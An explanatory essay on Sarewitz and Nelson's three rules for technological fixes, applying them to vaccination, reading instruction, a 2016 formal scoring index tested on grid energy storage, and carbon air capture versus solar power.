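# Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules for technological fixes, and what they say about AI as a solution

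## What is a technological fix, and why did Sarewitz and Nelson want rules for it?

A technological fix is the use of a technology to solve a social problem with little or no change in how people behave. Vaccines are the standard example, because they reduce measles without changing parents' opinions or children's habits. In December 2008 the journal *Nature* published a short opinion piece, "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", by Daniel Sarewitz, who studied science policy at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University. They proposed three tests for telling which social problems research and technology can fix, and which will probably persist however much a government spends on research. The piece drew on a nuclear physicist's argument from the 1960s that engineers could get round social problems, and on Nelson's own long attempt to explain why some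 human skills improve much faster than others.

### Weinberg's shortcut

The physicist was Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre in Tennessee. He coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, and Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, follows the idea through his letters. That August, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of rioting in the Watts district of Los Angeles. Two days after it ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser, suggesting that the government air-condition slum dwellings. He reasoned that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, so cooler homes might make them rarer while deeper social changes took effect. In a second letter he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. His evidence was thin, a correlation someone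 had shown him between hot weather and riots in India. He granted that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless", but said it might work.

Weinberg's general reasoning was stronger than that example. He argued that solving a social problem means persuading many people to behave differently, which is slower and less certain than building something, even something as hard to build as the atomic bomb. So he asked how far people could get round social problems "by reducing them to technological problems", as Pielke quotes him in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*. The intrauterine device was the clearest example. Before it, Weinberg wrote, birth control meant convincing a great many individuals to change their habits and outlook. The device still required a decision, but it required far less daily motivation. Safer cars worked in a similar way. Ralph Nader,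 the consumer campaigner, wanted manufacturers to build vehicles that protected bad drivers, and Weinberg sent him what Johnston describes as a fan letter.

Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, finds Weinberg's idea in the earlier speeches of Howard Scott, who led the American technocrats, a movement that wanted technologists to govern in place of politicians. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling from the crowded running boards. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop the falls. Engineers then built cars without these platforms.

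Weinberg applied the idea well beyond streetcars. He counted the hydrogen bomb as a fix for war because it relied on self-preservation and did not require anyone to become a better person. He wondered in a letter whether technology would "make social science obsolete". For a while in 1967 he promoted a wall between North and South Vietnam, but he dropped the idea as "very amateurish" after his colleagues looked at it.

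Social scientists objected. Nearly a decade after Weinberg's first speeches on technological fixes, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer called his solutions "reductionistic". They accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine, which they thought fitted values that people already held. But they thought poverty was different, because it depends partly on how people stand relative to others and on what they have come to expect. Weinberg replied that social fixes have side effects too, and go wrong more often than technological ones. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner who had promoted technological solutions before Weinberg did, attacked Weinberg's plan for huge nuclear-powered complexes that would desalinate seawater and run farms and industry. Meier said similar schemes had failed because their planners neglected law, custom, education and management.

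Shared values don't fully explain the difference between the vaccine and the bad cases, though. Few people object to a cooler flat, but Weinberg's air conditioners are a doubtful fix because heat may have had little to do with the Watts riots compared with racism, poverty and lack of opportunity. Neither Weinberg nor his critics had a general way to tell promising fixes from the others.

Later critics called the attitude behind Weinberg's larger hopes "solutionism", the habit of treating complex social problems as puzzles that a technology can solve. Gilles Paquet, a Canadian economist who wrote about governance, used the word in 2005 for the tendency to see public issues as puzzles with a solution, when they may be problems that allow only a response. Evgeny Morozov made it widely known with his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, which attacked Silicon Valley's readiness to recast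 complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. Solutionism is an attitude, whereas a technological fix is a tool that may work. A nurse can vaccinate children without holding any view about technology in general, and a convinced solutionist will sometimes back a device that does its job. Weinberg promoted technological fixes and was also a solutionist. He told a colleague that it would be "a neat trick" to convert social problems into technological ones, and he was looking for a general method of doing it.

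### The moon and the ghetto

Nelson came to the subject through a puzzle about failure. Shortly before the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought a group of poor Black families to confront Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, and told him that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Paine answered that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead*. Other policy makers of the 1960s were more confident. Excited by missiles and rockets, they tried the planning and budgeting methods of those programmes on the "urban crisis", a transfer that the historian von Hoffman calls improbable.

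In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. At the time, he thought much of the trouble lay with the people analysing those problems. Economists, policy specialists and technologists each understood the problems in their own terms and disputed everyone else's. He recommended open-minded dialogue and a sequence of experiments.

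In later work, Nelson looked more closely at know-how, the knowledge of how to get something done, whether people, organisations or devices hold it. Know-how advances very unevenly. His lecture slides, *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, contrast information technology with housing construction, medical care with education, and managing a computer system with managing an economy. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) added global warming as a prime example of a need for new technology that had so far been hard to meet.

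### Why computers improve faster than schools

Nelson gives his fullest explanation in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), which starts from a heart operation. The surgeon and the anaesthetist each have their own skills, some of which neither could put into words. A good deal of what the team can do depends on its drugs, instruments and monitors, whose design nobody in the room may fully understand. Somebody also has to coordinate the work. Nelson calls the recipe-like part of such know-how physical technology, and the part that concerns dividing and coordinating work social technology. Every complicated activity involves both. In teaching, the social and unspoken part is much larger than the recipe-like part.

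Money partly explains why progress is uneven. Drug companies neglect certain tropical diseases, for example, because the patients are poor. But many needs remain unmet even where a successful firm would earn a great deal. Even within medicine, Nelson pointed out in 2002, researchers had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer. The strength of the underlying science is a more likely explanation. Nelson and the economist Edward Wolff had found that industries advance faster when they draw on strong sciences. That finding doesn't explain, however, why some practices have a strong science behind them and others a weak one.

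Nelson proposed that a useful applied science develops where the practice lends itself to experiment, whereas people tend to suppose that science comes first and better practice follows. Nobody can fully foresee how a new design will perform, so technologies improve by trial, with many people building on each other's results. For a trial to teach anything, engineers must be able to isolate the technology from its surroundings, vary it under controlled conditions and see clearly what happened. The improved version must then work in ordinary use roughly as it did in the laboratory, and other people must be able to repeat it. Where all this holds, results accumulate, and the practice raises problems from which a science can develop. Materials science, for example, got much of its stimulus from the transistor and the integrated circuit.

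A technological fix needs very little theory at the start. Ships' doctors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. They could learn this because lime juice is a well-defined substance and sailors seldom go badly wrong when told to drink it.

Teaching fails these conditions at almost every point. A method succeeds in a university's experimental school, but other schools cannot reproduce the result. They may have left out something essential, since nobody can say exactly what the original teachers did, or the pupils or the rest of the class may have been different. The lasting effects may take years to appear, and people may then disagree over which effects count. Nelson quotes a 1999 report by the US National Research Council, which found that pupils arrive with preconceptions about how the world works, and that unless a teacher engages these, pupils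 may learn new ideas for the test and then revert. This finding is useful, but it gives teachers only general guidance, much less specific than an instruction like "drink this". Brain research offers finer and more reliable findings, but it does so by studying carefully controlled situations that are very different from a classroom.

Nelson notes that medical research, like education research, is weak where the effects of a treatment cannot be isolated from everything else in a person's life, as with obesity. Breast cancer treatments were largely physical, yet doctors argued for decades over which of them worked because they could not get clear evidence. Nelson takes this as support for his view that clear feedback is necessary for progress. It also means that putting a remedy into a physical object does not guarantee progress. *How medical know-how progresses* (Nelson, Buterbaugh and colleagues,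 2011) lists learning in clinical practice as a source of progress alongside basic research and new technology.

Nelson called his explanation "very preliminary", and the evidence for it is largely contrasting cases whose outcomes he already knew when he picked them. If the effects of teaching are as hard to measure as he says, it is also hard to establish that teaching in schools has barely improved in a century. But he claims only that it is "not clear" that the ability to educate children has advanced much. That is enough for his purpose, because a field in which nobody can tell whether a new method is better will have trouble building on any successes it has.

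One remedy that follows from the theory is to make the practice more like a machine. Factory managers did this by breaking work into explicit routines and then automating it, which let engineers experiment on the machinery. Schools could go some way in the same direction with programmed instruction. They could go further by controlling the pupils, but Nelson objects to that. He asks whether society would drug children who seem likely to disrupt a class, or jail parents whose children skip school, and remarks that a "Brave New World is not all that attractive". Weinberg had likewise disclaimed any wish to hand out the happiness pills in that novel. So Nelson thinks social know-how improves slowly partly because people choose not to accept such controls.

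### The occasion of the 2008 piece

Sarewitz had a different complaint. Governments justify spending on science by promising wealth, solutions to social problems and better-informed decisions. In *Science Policy in Its Social Context* (2004), Sarewitz, Foladori and colleagues found a persistent gap between promise and performance in all three areas, and partly blamed policy makers for giving too little thought to the society in which the science was supposed to work. Sarewitz had been a consultant to the science committee of the US House of Representatives from 1989 to 1993, and had written *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996), on science and the politics of progress. He then helped found the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, which he ran at Columbia, Nelson's university, until 2003 and later co-directed at Arizona State.

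Nelson, who died in January 2025 at the age of 94, was one of the founders of modern evolutionary economics, in which firms and technologies vary and compete, and the survivors are known only afterwards. He had also been on the staff of President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers. In the years just before the *Nature* piece, he was working with a group at Columbia on how medical understanding and practice had progressed in several disease areas, so he was thinking a lot about vaccines and treatments. He and Sarewitz had already published a longer paper, *Progress in Know-How: Its Origins and Limits*, in the journal *Innovations* in 2008.

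The *Nature* piece was for people who decide where research money goes. The account of it here, including its wording, comes from Arizona State's release of 18 December 2008, *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes*, and from later works that discuss it. Sarewitz said in the release that the rules would help policy makers recognise where research could bring "rapid progress on social problems", and where more research was unlikely to help much in the short or medium term. He wanted governments to describe the second kind of research honestly, as exploration with a significant chance of failure, but did not tell them to abandon it.

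Sarewitz and Nelson were also friendlier to technological fixes than many of Weinberg's critics had been. A good fix, in a passage that Pielke quotes, lets people keep "the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other routes to action. It offers "technical resolution" but no "moral absolution". But people may disagree about whether a technology is a solution at all. Pielke observes that some people see contraception, one of Weinberg's first examples, as a solution to unwanted pregnancy, while others see it as a licence for immoral behaviour. It solves nothing for anyone whose aim is to change that behaviour. The three rules therefore concern what a technology can accomplish. They cover whether it contains most of what links the problem to the solution, whether people can readily agree that it has worked, and whether research has a standardized technical core to improve, which is a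 part that works the same way wherever it is used.

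## What do the three rules say, and how do they work?

Sarewitz and Nelson based their argument on comparing vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Both matter to governments and have a large research literature, but research has done far more for vaccination. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, a blog post about the *Nature* piece, Hill writes that vaccines work everywhere and researchers largely agree about them, while the best way to teach reading varies with the setting and researchers have reached no consensus. The rules are an attempt to explain this difference.

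### The cause–effect rule

Under the first rule, a technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A child catches measles because her immune system has never encountered the virus, and a vaccine exposes it to a safe version. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine give about 97% protection, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). It matters little who gives the vaccine, as long as it has been kept cold and is injected properly. The nurse doesn't have to motivate the child or know anything about her family. Sarewitz and Nelson pointed out that vaccination routinely succeeds in the United States despite a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system", as quoted in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

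A reading scheme contains much less of what determines whether a child learns to read. The book may set out a good sequence of lessons, but the teacher still has to notice which child is guessing at words and decide what to do about it. Results also depend on the child's vocabulary, the rest of the class and the hours the school sets aside. Sarewitz and Nelson argued that results are much harder to improve when no device contains the necessary knowledge, so that people have to apply it through training, incentives, organisations or public policies.

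Pielke explains the rule more loosely, as a requirement that a technology do what its makers advertise. This version leaves out why Weinberg's air conditioners were a doubtful fix for riots. They would have cooled rooms as advertised, but any link between a cooler room and a calmer city lay outside the machine. The rule therefore applies to a technology and a problem together, and an air conditioner may fail it as a fix for riots but pass it as a fix for heatstroke. Pielke rightly adds that passing does not settle whether to use a technology. Dams store water reliably but also damage the environment, and people disagree about how to weigh the two.

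### The assessment rule

The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects of a fix by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria". Polio vaccination easily meets this rule. Pielke contrasts one year in the early 1950s, when the United States had almost 58,000 cases and more than 3,000 deaths, with the year 2000, when it had no cases. Anyone can judge the effect from those figures, whatever they think about medicine or government.

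Sarewitz and Nelson thought this clarity "allows policy and operational coordination to emerge among diverse actors and institutions", from parents and doctors to insurers, school districts, manufacturers and regulators. A parent wants a healthy child, while an insurer wants to avoid a hospital bill. If both accept that the vaccine prevents the disease, both have a reason to support it without having to agree on values.

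The American vaccine system before 2025 shows how much organisation can depend on shared evidence. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes the steps. A company tested its vaccine in a series of ever larger trials, often over several years. The Food and Drug Administration helped to design the trials and reviewed the results before licensing the vaccine. For a year or two before licensing, a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, worked every month with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using data from insurers, universities, health departments and companies. The committee's decision influenced who could get the vaccine and whether insurance would pay. Most parents heard little of this and followed their doctor's advice.

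Reading instruction has no agreed measure of success comparable to the number of polio cases. A teaching method may help children sound out words at six but do little for their understanding of a story at ten, and teachers disagree about which result matters more. A school that likes its present method can usually find some measure on which the method does well.

Pielke also notices a weakness in the vaccine case. When a vaccine succeeds, people stop seeing the disease and so lose the most persuasive evidence for the vaccine. Few people of his generation have seen a case of polio. He suggests that vaccination may now depend more on trust in public health than on anything parents can observe.

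### The core rule

According to the third rule, research is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists". For vaccination, the core is the vaccine itself, which is more than two centuries old. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that it came from "empiricism guided by folk wisdom" and owed little to basic research. Country people believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox, and in 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tested the idea on a boy. Nobody then knew what a virus was. In a working paper on medical know-how, revised in January 2008, Nelson pointed out that the early vaccines came many years before any understanding of how they worked. Researchers could still make progress because they had a specific vaccine to alter and an earlier version to compare it with.

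Cataract surgery developed similarly. Surgeons now replace the clouded lens with a plastic one, and Nelson noted that hardly any of the inventions behind this depended on a better understanding of the eye. Theory does help, particularly once a core exists. Knowledge of the immune system later made new vaccines easier to develop. The COVID-19 vaccines came quickly partly because researchers had already spent decades working on messenger RNA, which the vaccines use. Pielke takes this as a reason not to expect many fixes that need a fundamentally new breakthrough.

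AIDS is an awkward case for the rule. Nelson observed that scientists knew enough about the disease to see how valuable a vaccine would be, but the existing techniques for developing vaccines did not seem strong enough to produce one. Yet vaccine technology in general had a two-century-old core. An old and successful core is therefore not enough if it does not extend to the problem at hand, and it can be hard to tell beforehand whether it will.

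Research on reading has mostly tried to explain how children learn. The findings may be worth knowing, but there is no standard object to build them into.

### What happens when a problem fails the rules

The rules reinforce one another. Most of what makes a vaccine work is in the vaccine itself, so doctors in one city can use a trial from another to predict roughly what will happen. When the results are clear, researchers can see whether a new version works better than the old one, and so improve the core. If the new version has fewer side effects, opponents have less to object to. Sarewitz thought technologies that meet all three rules are powerful because they can "overcome the political and organizational obstacles" that usually slow social progress.

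In teaching reading, the same connections work in the other direction, for the reasons Nelson gave in his earlier account of uneven know-how. The rules condense that account into tests an official could apply to a research budget.

Sarewitz's advice for problems that fail the rules was mainly to be honest about what research is likely to achieve. Research programmes aimed at such problems "should neither be expected to succeed, nor be advertised" as likely to succeed soon. A government can still pay for research on how children learn to read, but it should not promise parents that the next programme will fix the schools. The advice is about research. A school may still do better with more teachers or more time for reading, even without new discoveries.

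British governments tended to name a challenge and leave researchers to decide what to study. Hill argued that, if the rules are sound, funders have grounds for choosing more of the topics themselves, since researchers are not always the best judges of where research will have most effect. But Hill defended research not aimed at a particular problem, because it can prove useful in ways nobody planned. A funder who backed only existing cores would never pay for the search for a new one, so a good deal depends on Sarewitz's category of long-term exploration.

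### When people refuse the vaccine

By the end of 2021, the COVID-19 vaccines had proved safe and effective, but about 60 million people in the United States had not taken them. Francis Collins gave that figure as he retired from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. "Maybe we underinvested in research on human behavior," he told PBS NewsHour. Lisa Margonelli quotes the interview in *Deus ex Technologica*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. She thought the belief in a technological rescue now looked "tragically misguided", given the refusals, the omicron variant, which seemed partly able to evade the vaccines, and the many people worldwide who had no access to vaccines.

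The refusals are a problem for Sarewitz and Nelson, since an unused vaccine protects nobody. But Collins's remedy, research on why people refuse vaccines, fits their rules badly because it has no standardized core and its findings have to work through persuasion. By the rules, a government should fund such research without expecting quick results.

Sarewitz and Nelson considered vaccine refusal in 2008. They said vaccines had met moral and practical opposition from the start, but it had not stopped the long-term advance of vaccine technology, because the effectiveness of vaccines is hard to argue against and steady improvement has tended to answer complaints about efficacy and risk.

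Recent American figures challenge that reply. MMR coverage among children starting kindergarten fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, Contagion Live reports. The share of children without the vaccine therefore rose from 4.8% to 7.6%, an increase of more than half. *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that more than three-quarters of states are below the 95% target. Parents are also claiming more exemptions from school vaccine requirements. CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* reports that 4.2% of children, or about 155,000, had exemptions, up from 3.6% a year earlier. This was the fourth record in a row, and the great majority of the exemptions were for non-medical reasons.

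Measles returned as vaccination coverage fell. The United States had under 300 cases in 2024 and 5,412 in 2026 by mid-November, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. A country loses this status when the same strain has circulated without a break for 12 months or more. In 2016, the Americas had become the first region in the world to eliminate measles, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

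The vaccine still protects a child who receives it about as well as any medical product can. But keeping measles out of a whole country requires at least 95% of children in every community to have both doses, which depends on their parents' consent. The vaccine therefore passes the cause–effect rule easily for a single child but much less easily for a country. Sarewitz and Nelson's reply holds for the technology's advance, which was its subject, but is less reassuring for a health minister who needs people to use the technology.

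The assessment rule holds up less well after these events, because the coordination that Sarewitz and Nelson described has partly broken down. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. A federal judge blocked the change in March because the agency had not consulted its expert committee. In August President Trump signed an executive order that called for similar cuts and for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate injections. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, found legal scholars doubtful that the order could change much by itself. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF also expects no sweeping effect, partly because states increasingly set their own policies instead of following federal recommendations.

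Americans used to be able to ask the CDC which vaccines it recommended, whether they could get them and how much disease there was. CIDRAP's *Vaccine recommendations and access, plus measles deaths*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in September 2026 that each question now had a different answer, none of which came from the CDC. Medical societies issue their own recommendations. Access depends on the state and the pharmacy chain. Many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for information, and Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that some have started writing their own.

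Even the count of deaths is in dispute. By mid-November 2026, state health departments had reported ten measles deaths that year, while the CDC listed six. Pennsylvania counts anyone with confirmed measles who dies within 30 days of the first symptoms, unless an unrelated event was the cause. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, asked the CDC to leave deaths reported by states out of the official total because he saw a lack of evidence that measles was involved. Officials made the death count controversial without any change in the vaccine or the disease, even though it is about as plain a criterion as public health has.

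Yet Kennedy's department still recommends MMR vaccination as the most effective way to prevent measles. The evidence of benefit is still clear, but the coordination that should follow from it has at least partly broken down, probably because most people never see the evidence themselves. They rely on an institution to report it, which works only while the various parties trust the same one. Some coordination has re-formed around the old evidence through medical societies and state governments, and more than nine in ten kindergartners still have the vaccine, a level of support that no method of teaching reading has ever had.

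### Reading since 2008

Sarewitz and Nelson claimed that no method or theory of teaching reading had achieved "long-term or widespread dominance", and that there was no compelling evidence that it was being taught more effectively, even over a century.

The first claim looks weaker than it did. The best-supported method is systematic phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds in a planned order. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, an expert group set up at the request of the US Congress, reported that children taught this way read better than children who had less phonics or none. The average advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of roughly two-thirds of it. Children who started early gained most, and older pupils gained little in comprehension. The *Nature* piece came out eight years after that report. The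 larger change since then has been political, as most American states have passed laws that push schools towards this kind of teaching.

Mississippi is the best-known case. Its 2013 law introduced reading coaches, teacher training and early screening, and required schools to hold back third-graders who could not pass a reading test. Its fourth-graders' average score on the main national reading test rose from 209 in 2013 to 219 in 2024, while the national public-school average fell from 221 to 214. Part of the rise may come from holding pupils back, since the weakest readers get an extra year of school before they take the fourth-grade test. Mississippi's eighth-graders scored about the same in 2024 as in 2013, while eighth-grade scores fell nationally.

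The second claim has held up better. In the longest-running series of American tests, the average score for nine-year-olds rose from 208 in 1971 to 221 in 2012, then fell to 215 by 2022. Seventeen-year-olds improved only slightly, from 285 in 1971 to 287 in 2012. The pupils also changed over that time, so the scores are only a rough guide to the quality of teaching.

Mississippi shows that a government can improve early reading within about a decade, faster than a reader of the 2008 piece would have expected. The state did this by retraining teachers, sending coaches into schools and changing the rules for moving up a grade, not by buying a better textbook. Because it made all these changes at once, another state cannot easily tell which ones it needs to copy.

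## Can the rules be made exact, and have they predicted well?

Sarewitz and Nelson did not specify how fully a technology must meet each rule, or how an official should judge one that meets two rules but fails the third. In 2016 three economists at the University of Zaragoza, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, tried to provide an answer in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*. They turned the rules into an index between 0 and 1 and used it to judge ways of storing electricity for the grid. Ten years later, we can compare their judgement with what happened. The 2008 piece also made a recommendation about climate research, which later events help to assess.

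### From three rules to one number

Almudi and fellow economists found that meeting the rules doesn't guarantee progress, because inventors keep running into surprises. They also found that some important advances came without the rules. Alessandro Volta, for example, made the first electric battery with no established science behind him and no standardized core to improve, and he owed his first results partly to chance. The economists concluded that the rules are best used for screening. An official can use them to discard unpromising routes, then fund several of the remaining ones at the same time.

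Volta is a weak counterexample to the original rules, though. He was not trying to solve a social problem, and Sarewitz and Nelson claimed only that research is "most likely" to be decisive when it improves an existing core.

The economists changed the rules when they restated them. They put the core rule second and the assessment rule third, which is harmless. But Sarewitz and Nelson required a core that already exists, while under the 2016 version a technology need only seem capable of developing one. An official can check whether a vaccine exists but has to forecast whether a core will develop, and the rules were supposed to help with forecasting. Under the new cause–effect rule, a technology rates higher if scientists understand how it works, which they did not for the early vaccines and lime juice. The assessment rule now depends partly on how cheaply and easily engineers can experiment.

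To use the index, an official asks experts to score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and takes the average or the most common answer. For a cautious official, the index is:

F1 = the product, over the three rules, of (3p² − 2p³)^(1/3)

Here p is the score on one rule. The expression in brackets turns 0.2 into about 0.10 and 0.8 into about 0.90, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. A cautious official therefore gives little credit for weak evidence and becomes confident only when a technology scores above 0.5. The cube root of the product of the three results is their geometric mean, an average that a single low value pulls down sharply. A technology that scores 0.8 on two rules and 0.2 on the other gets 0.44 overall, less than the 0.50 for a technology that scores 0.5 on all three.

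A second index, F2, suits an official who badly wants something new. It replaces the expression in brackets with (1 − e^−p)/(1 − e^−1), which rises fastest at low scores, so a score of 0.2 counts as 0.29. Either official then sets a threshold, which may depend on the budget, and funds everything that reaches it. The economists set the threshold at 0.5.

They tried the method on dyes. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, dyers got their colours from plants, insects and minerals. The result depended on the source and the workman's skill, nobody knew the chemistry, and methods had changed little. Makers of synthetic dyes could identify the substance that produced a colour, alter it and test the new version in a laboratory. They counted low as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. Natural dyes got 0.2 for cause and effect, 0.2 for the core and 0.5 for assessment, which gives an F1 of about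 0.18. Synthetic dyes got 0.8 on every rule and an F1 of about 0.90.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because synthetic dyes had won about a century before anyone chose the scores. An official in 1860 might have scored the dyes differently. Almudi and colleagues also score natural dyes inconsistently, rating them "low" on assessment in the discussion but entering a medium score in the table. A low score would bring the index down from 0.18 to 0.10. Synthetic dyes win either way, but in a closer contest such a slip could change which technology gets funded.

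A more serious difficulty is that a score of zero on any one rule makes the whole index zero. The economists call this a veto and justify it by saying that each rule is essential, although they have just argued that technologies can advance without meeting the rules. The veto never applies in their examples, because the lowest grade they give is 0.2. Even so, Volta's battery would score only 0.21, with 0.2 on the two rules it failed and 0.8 on assessment, and a cautious official would have rejected it.

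### The battery forecast

Grids that rely on wind and solar power need storage because neither source follows demand. Almudi and colleagues scored five ways to store energy on a large scale.

| Technology | Cause–effect | Assessment | Core | F1 (cautious) | F2 (eager) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Pumped hydropower | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flywheels | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
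| Compressed air | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Superconducting magnets | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Pumped hydropower uses spare electricity to pump water uphill, then runs the water back down through turbines. It is well established but needs the right landscape. Compressed air storage needs suitable geology. Flywheels store energy in a heavy spinning cylinder, and those designed for high power usually have low capacity. Superconducting magnets have to be kept extremely cold.

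Batteries ranked first on both indices. A cautious official would fund only batteries, while an eager one would also fund pumped hydropower. But Almudi and colleagues doubted that any of the five technologies would solve the problem within a reasonable time, and thought the world might need something significantly new. They wrote that batteries big enough for large-scale storage were "physically unfeasible".

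In late 2017 Tesla completed a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia. In 2025 the world added 108 gigawatts of battery storage, about 40% more than in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *Battery storage is expanding beyond emergency grid support* (Nordqvist, 2026). About 80% of the new storage was utility-scale. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by more than half between 2016 and 2025, to a little over $100 per kilowatt-hour, and packs for grid storage were even cheaper.

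BloombergNEF's *Energy Storage Growth Surge Goes Global* (2026) forecasts that energy storage additions will grow by another 45% in 2026. In Europe, storage capacity overtook nuclear capacity in the second quarter of the year (Colthorpe, 2026, *There is now more installed energy storage capacity than nuclear in Europe*). But in China, which accounted for around 60% of the batteries added in 2025, storage installations fell to 22 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, the country's first half-year decline (Xiao, 2026, *China's half-year energy storage deployments post first-ever decline to 22GW/59GWh*).

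A gigawatt, however, measures how fast a battery can deliver power, not how long it can keep going. China's new installations could hold 59 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 2.7 hours at full power. That is very useful for moving midday solar power into the evening, and the climate consultancy Ember speaks of an era of "anytime solar", according to Bonner (2026), in *Battery storage unlocks the era of 'anytime solar'*. But a few hours of storage will not supply a country through two windless weeks in winter. The economists were wrong that large-scale batteries were physically impossible, but they may still be right that batteries alone are not enough.

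The mistake came from a wrong belief about engineering, not from the rules. Almudi and colleagues accepted that batteries rest on solid chemistry, work the same way anywhere, share a basic design and are easy to experiment with when small. On those grounds batteries deserved 0.8 on every rule, which would have given them the same 0.90 as synthetic dyes. The economists instead gave them 0.5 on each rule, every time because of the supposed problem of scale. But a grid battery consists of many small cells, so engineers can improve the cell and then add more of them. This is easier to see now than it was in 2016, and the ranking itself held up well. An official who followed it would have backed the right technology of the five.

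Two of the economists, Almudi and Fatas-Villafranca (2022), restated the rules in an encyclopedia of innovation economics. In their entry, *Sarewitz-Nelson rules (for innovative choice and technology policy)*, they kept the 2016 order and called the rules and their formal version "a fundamental instrument" for companies and governments. The two examples from 2016 only weakly support that claim, because the outcome of one was already known and the other relied on a bad premise.

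### Air capture or solar panels

Sarewitz and Nelson made a bolder judgement themselves in the last part of their 2008 piece, where they applied the rules to climate change. Hill reports that they concluded research should focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on energy sources with low or zero emissions. Markusson, Gjefsen and colleagues, in *The political economy of technical fixes*, read the piece as preferring air capture to capture at power stations. Air capture was attractive partly for political reasons. Pease (2009), in *How Might We Cool The Earth?*, thought the engineering about as difficult as fitting capture equipment to coal plants, but air capture did not need the plant owners' cooperation.

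The choice of carbon dioxide removal seems at first to fit the rules. A machine that removes the gas acts directly on the cause of the warming, wherever the gas came from. Its operators can count the tonnes removed, and engineers already knew how to scrub carbon dioxide from the air inside submarines.

The choice also fitted what people believed about costs. Pielke (2009), in *David Keith on Air Capture*, quotes the physicist David Keith, who wrote that cutting emissions with rooftop solar panels could easily cost more than $500 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Some investors believed air capture could come closer to $100. Keith estimated that the whole field was spending less than $3 million a year. In *FAQ to Accompany Pielke (2009) on Air Capture*, Pielke asked whether it would be easier to transform the world's energy system and the habits of billions of people within a few decades, or to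 engineer a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. He leaned "pretty strongly" towards the engineering.

Solar power then became one of the cheapest sources of electricity. The average cost of power from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. The cost of air capture remained much less certain. In 2011 an expert panel put it at no less than $600 a tonne. Columbia University's *Yes, We Can Afford to Remove Carbon from Air* (2011) replied that this was an upper limit and that air capture, like wind and solar energy, was "within striking distance" of being affordable. One of its writers was involved with an air-capture company. In 2018 Keith's company, Carbon Engineering, published a design with estimated costs of $94 to $232 a tonne. Even at those prices, offsetting the world's emissions would cost $3 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year, according to R Street's *About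 that new “cheap” technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air*. Customers in the 2020s have mostly paid several hundred dollars a tonne or more.

The difference in scale is larger still. Climeworks' Mammoth plant in Iceland, the world's biggest direct air capture plant when it opened in 2024, was designed to capture 36,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Solar panels generated about 2,000 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. If each megawatt-hour replaced electricity that would have emitted about half a tonne of carbon dioxide, roughly the average, the panels avoided around a billion tonnes, nearly 28,000 times Mammoth's annual capacity. RMI's *Make or Break for Direct Air Capture* calls the industry "embryonic", and Romm (2023), in *Why direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS) is not scalable*, does not expect it to reach a large scale.

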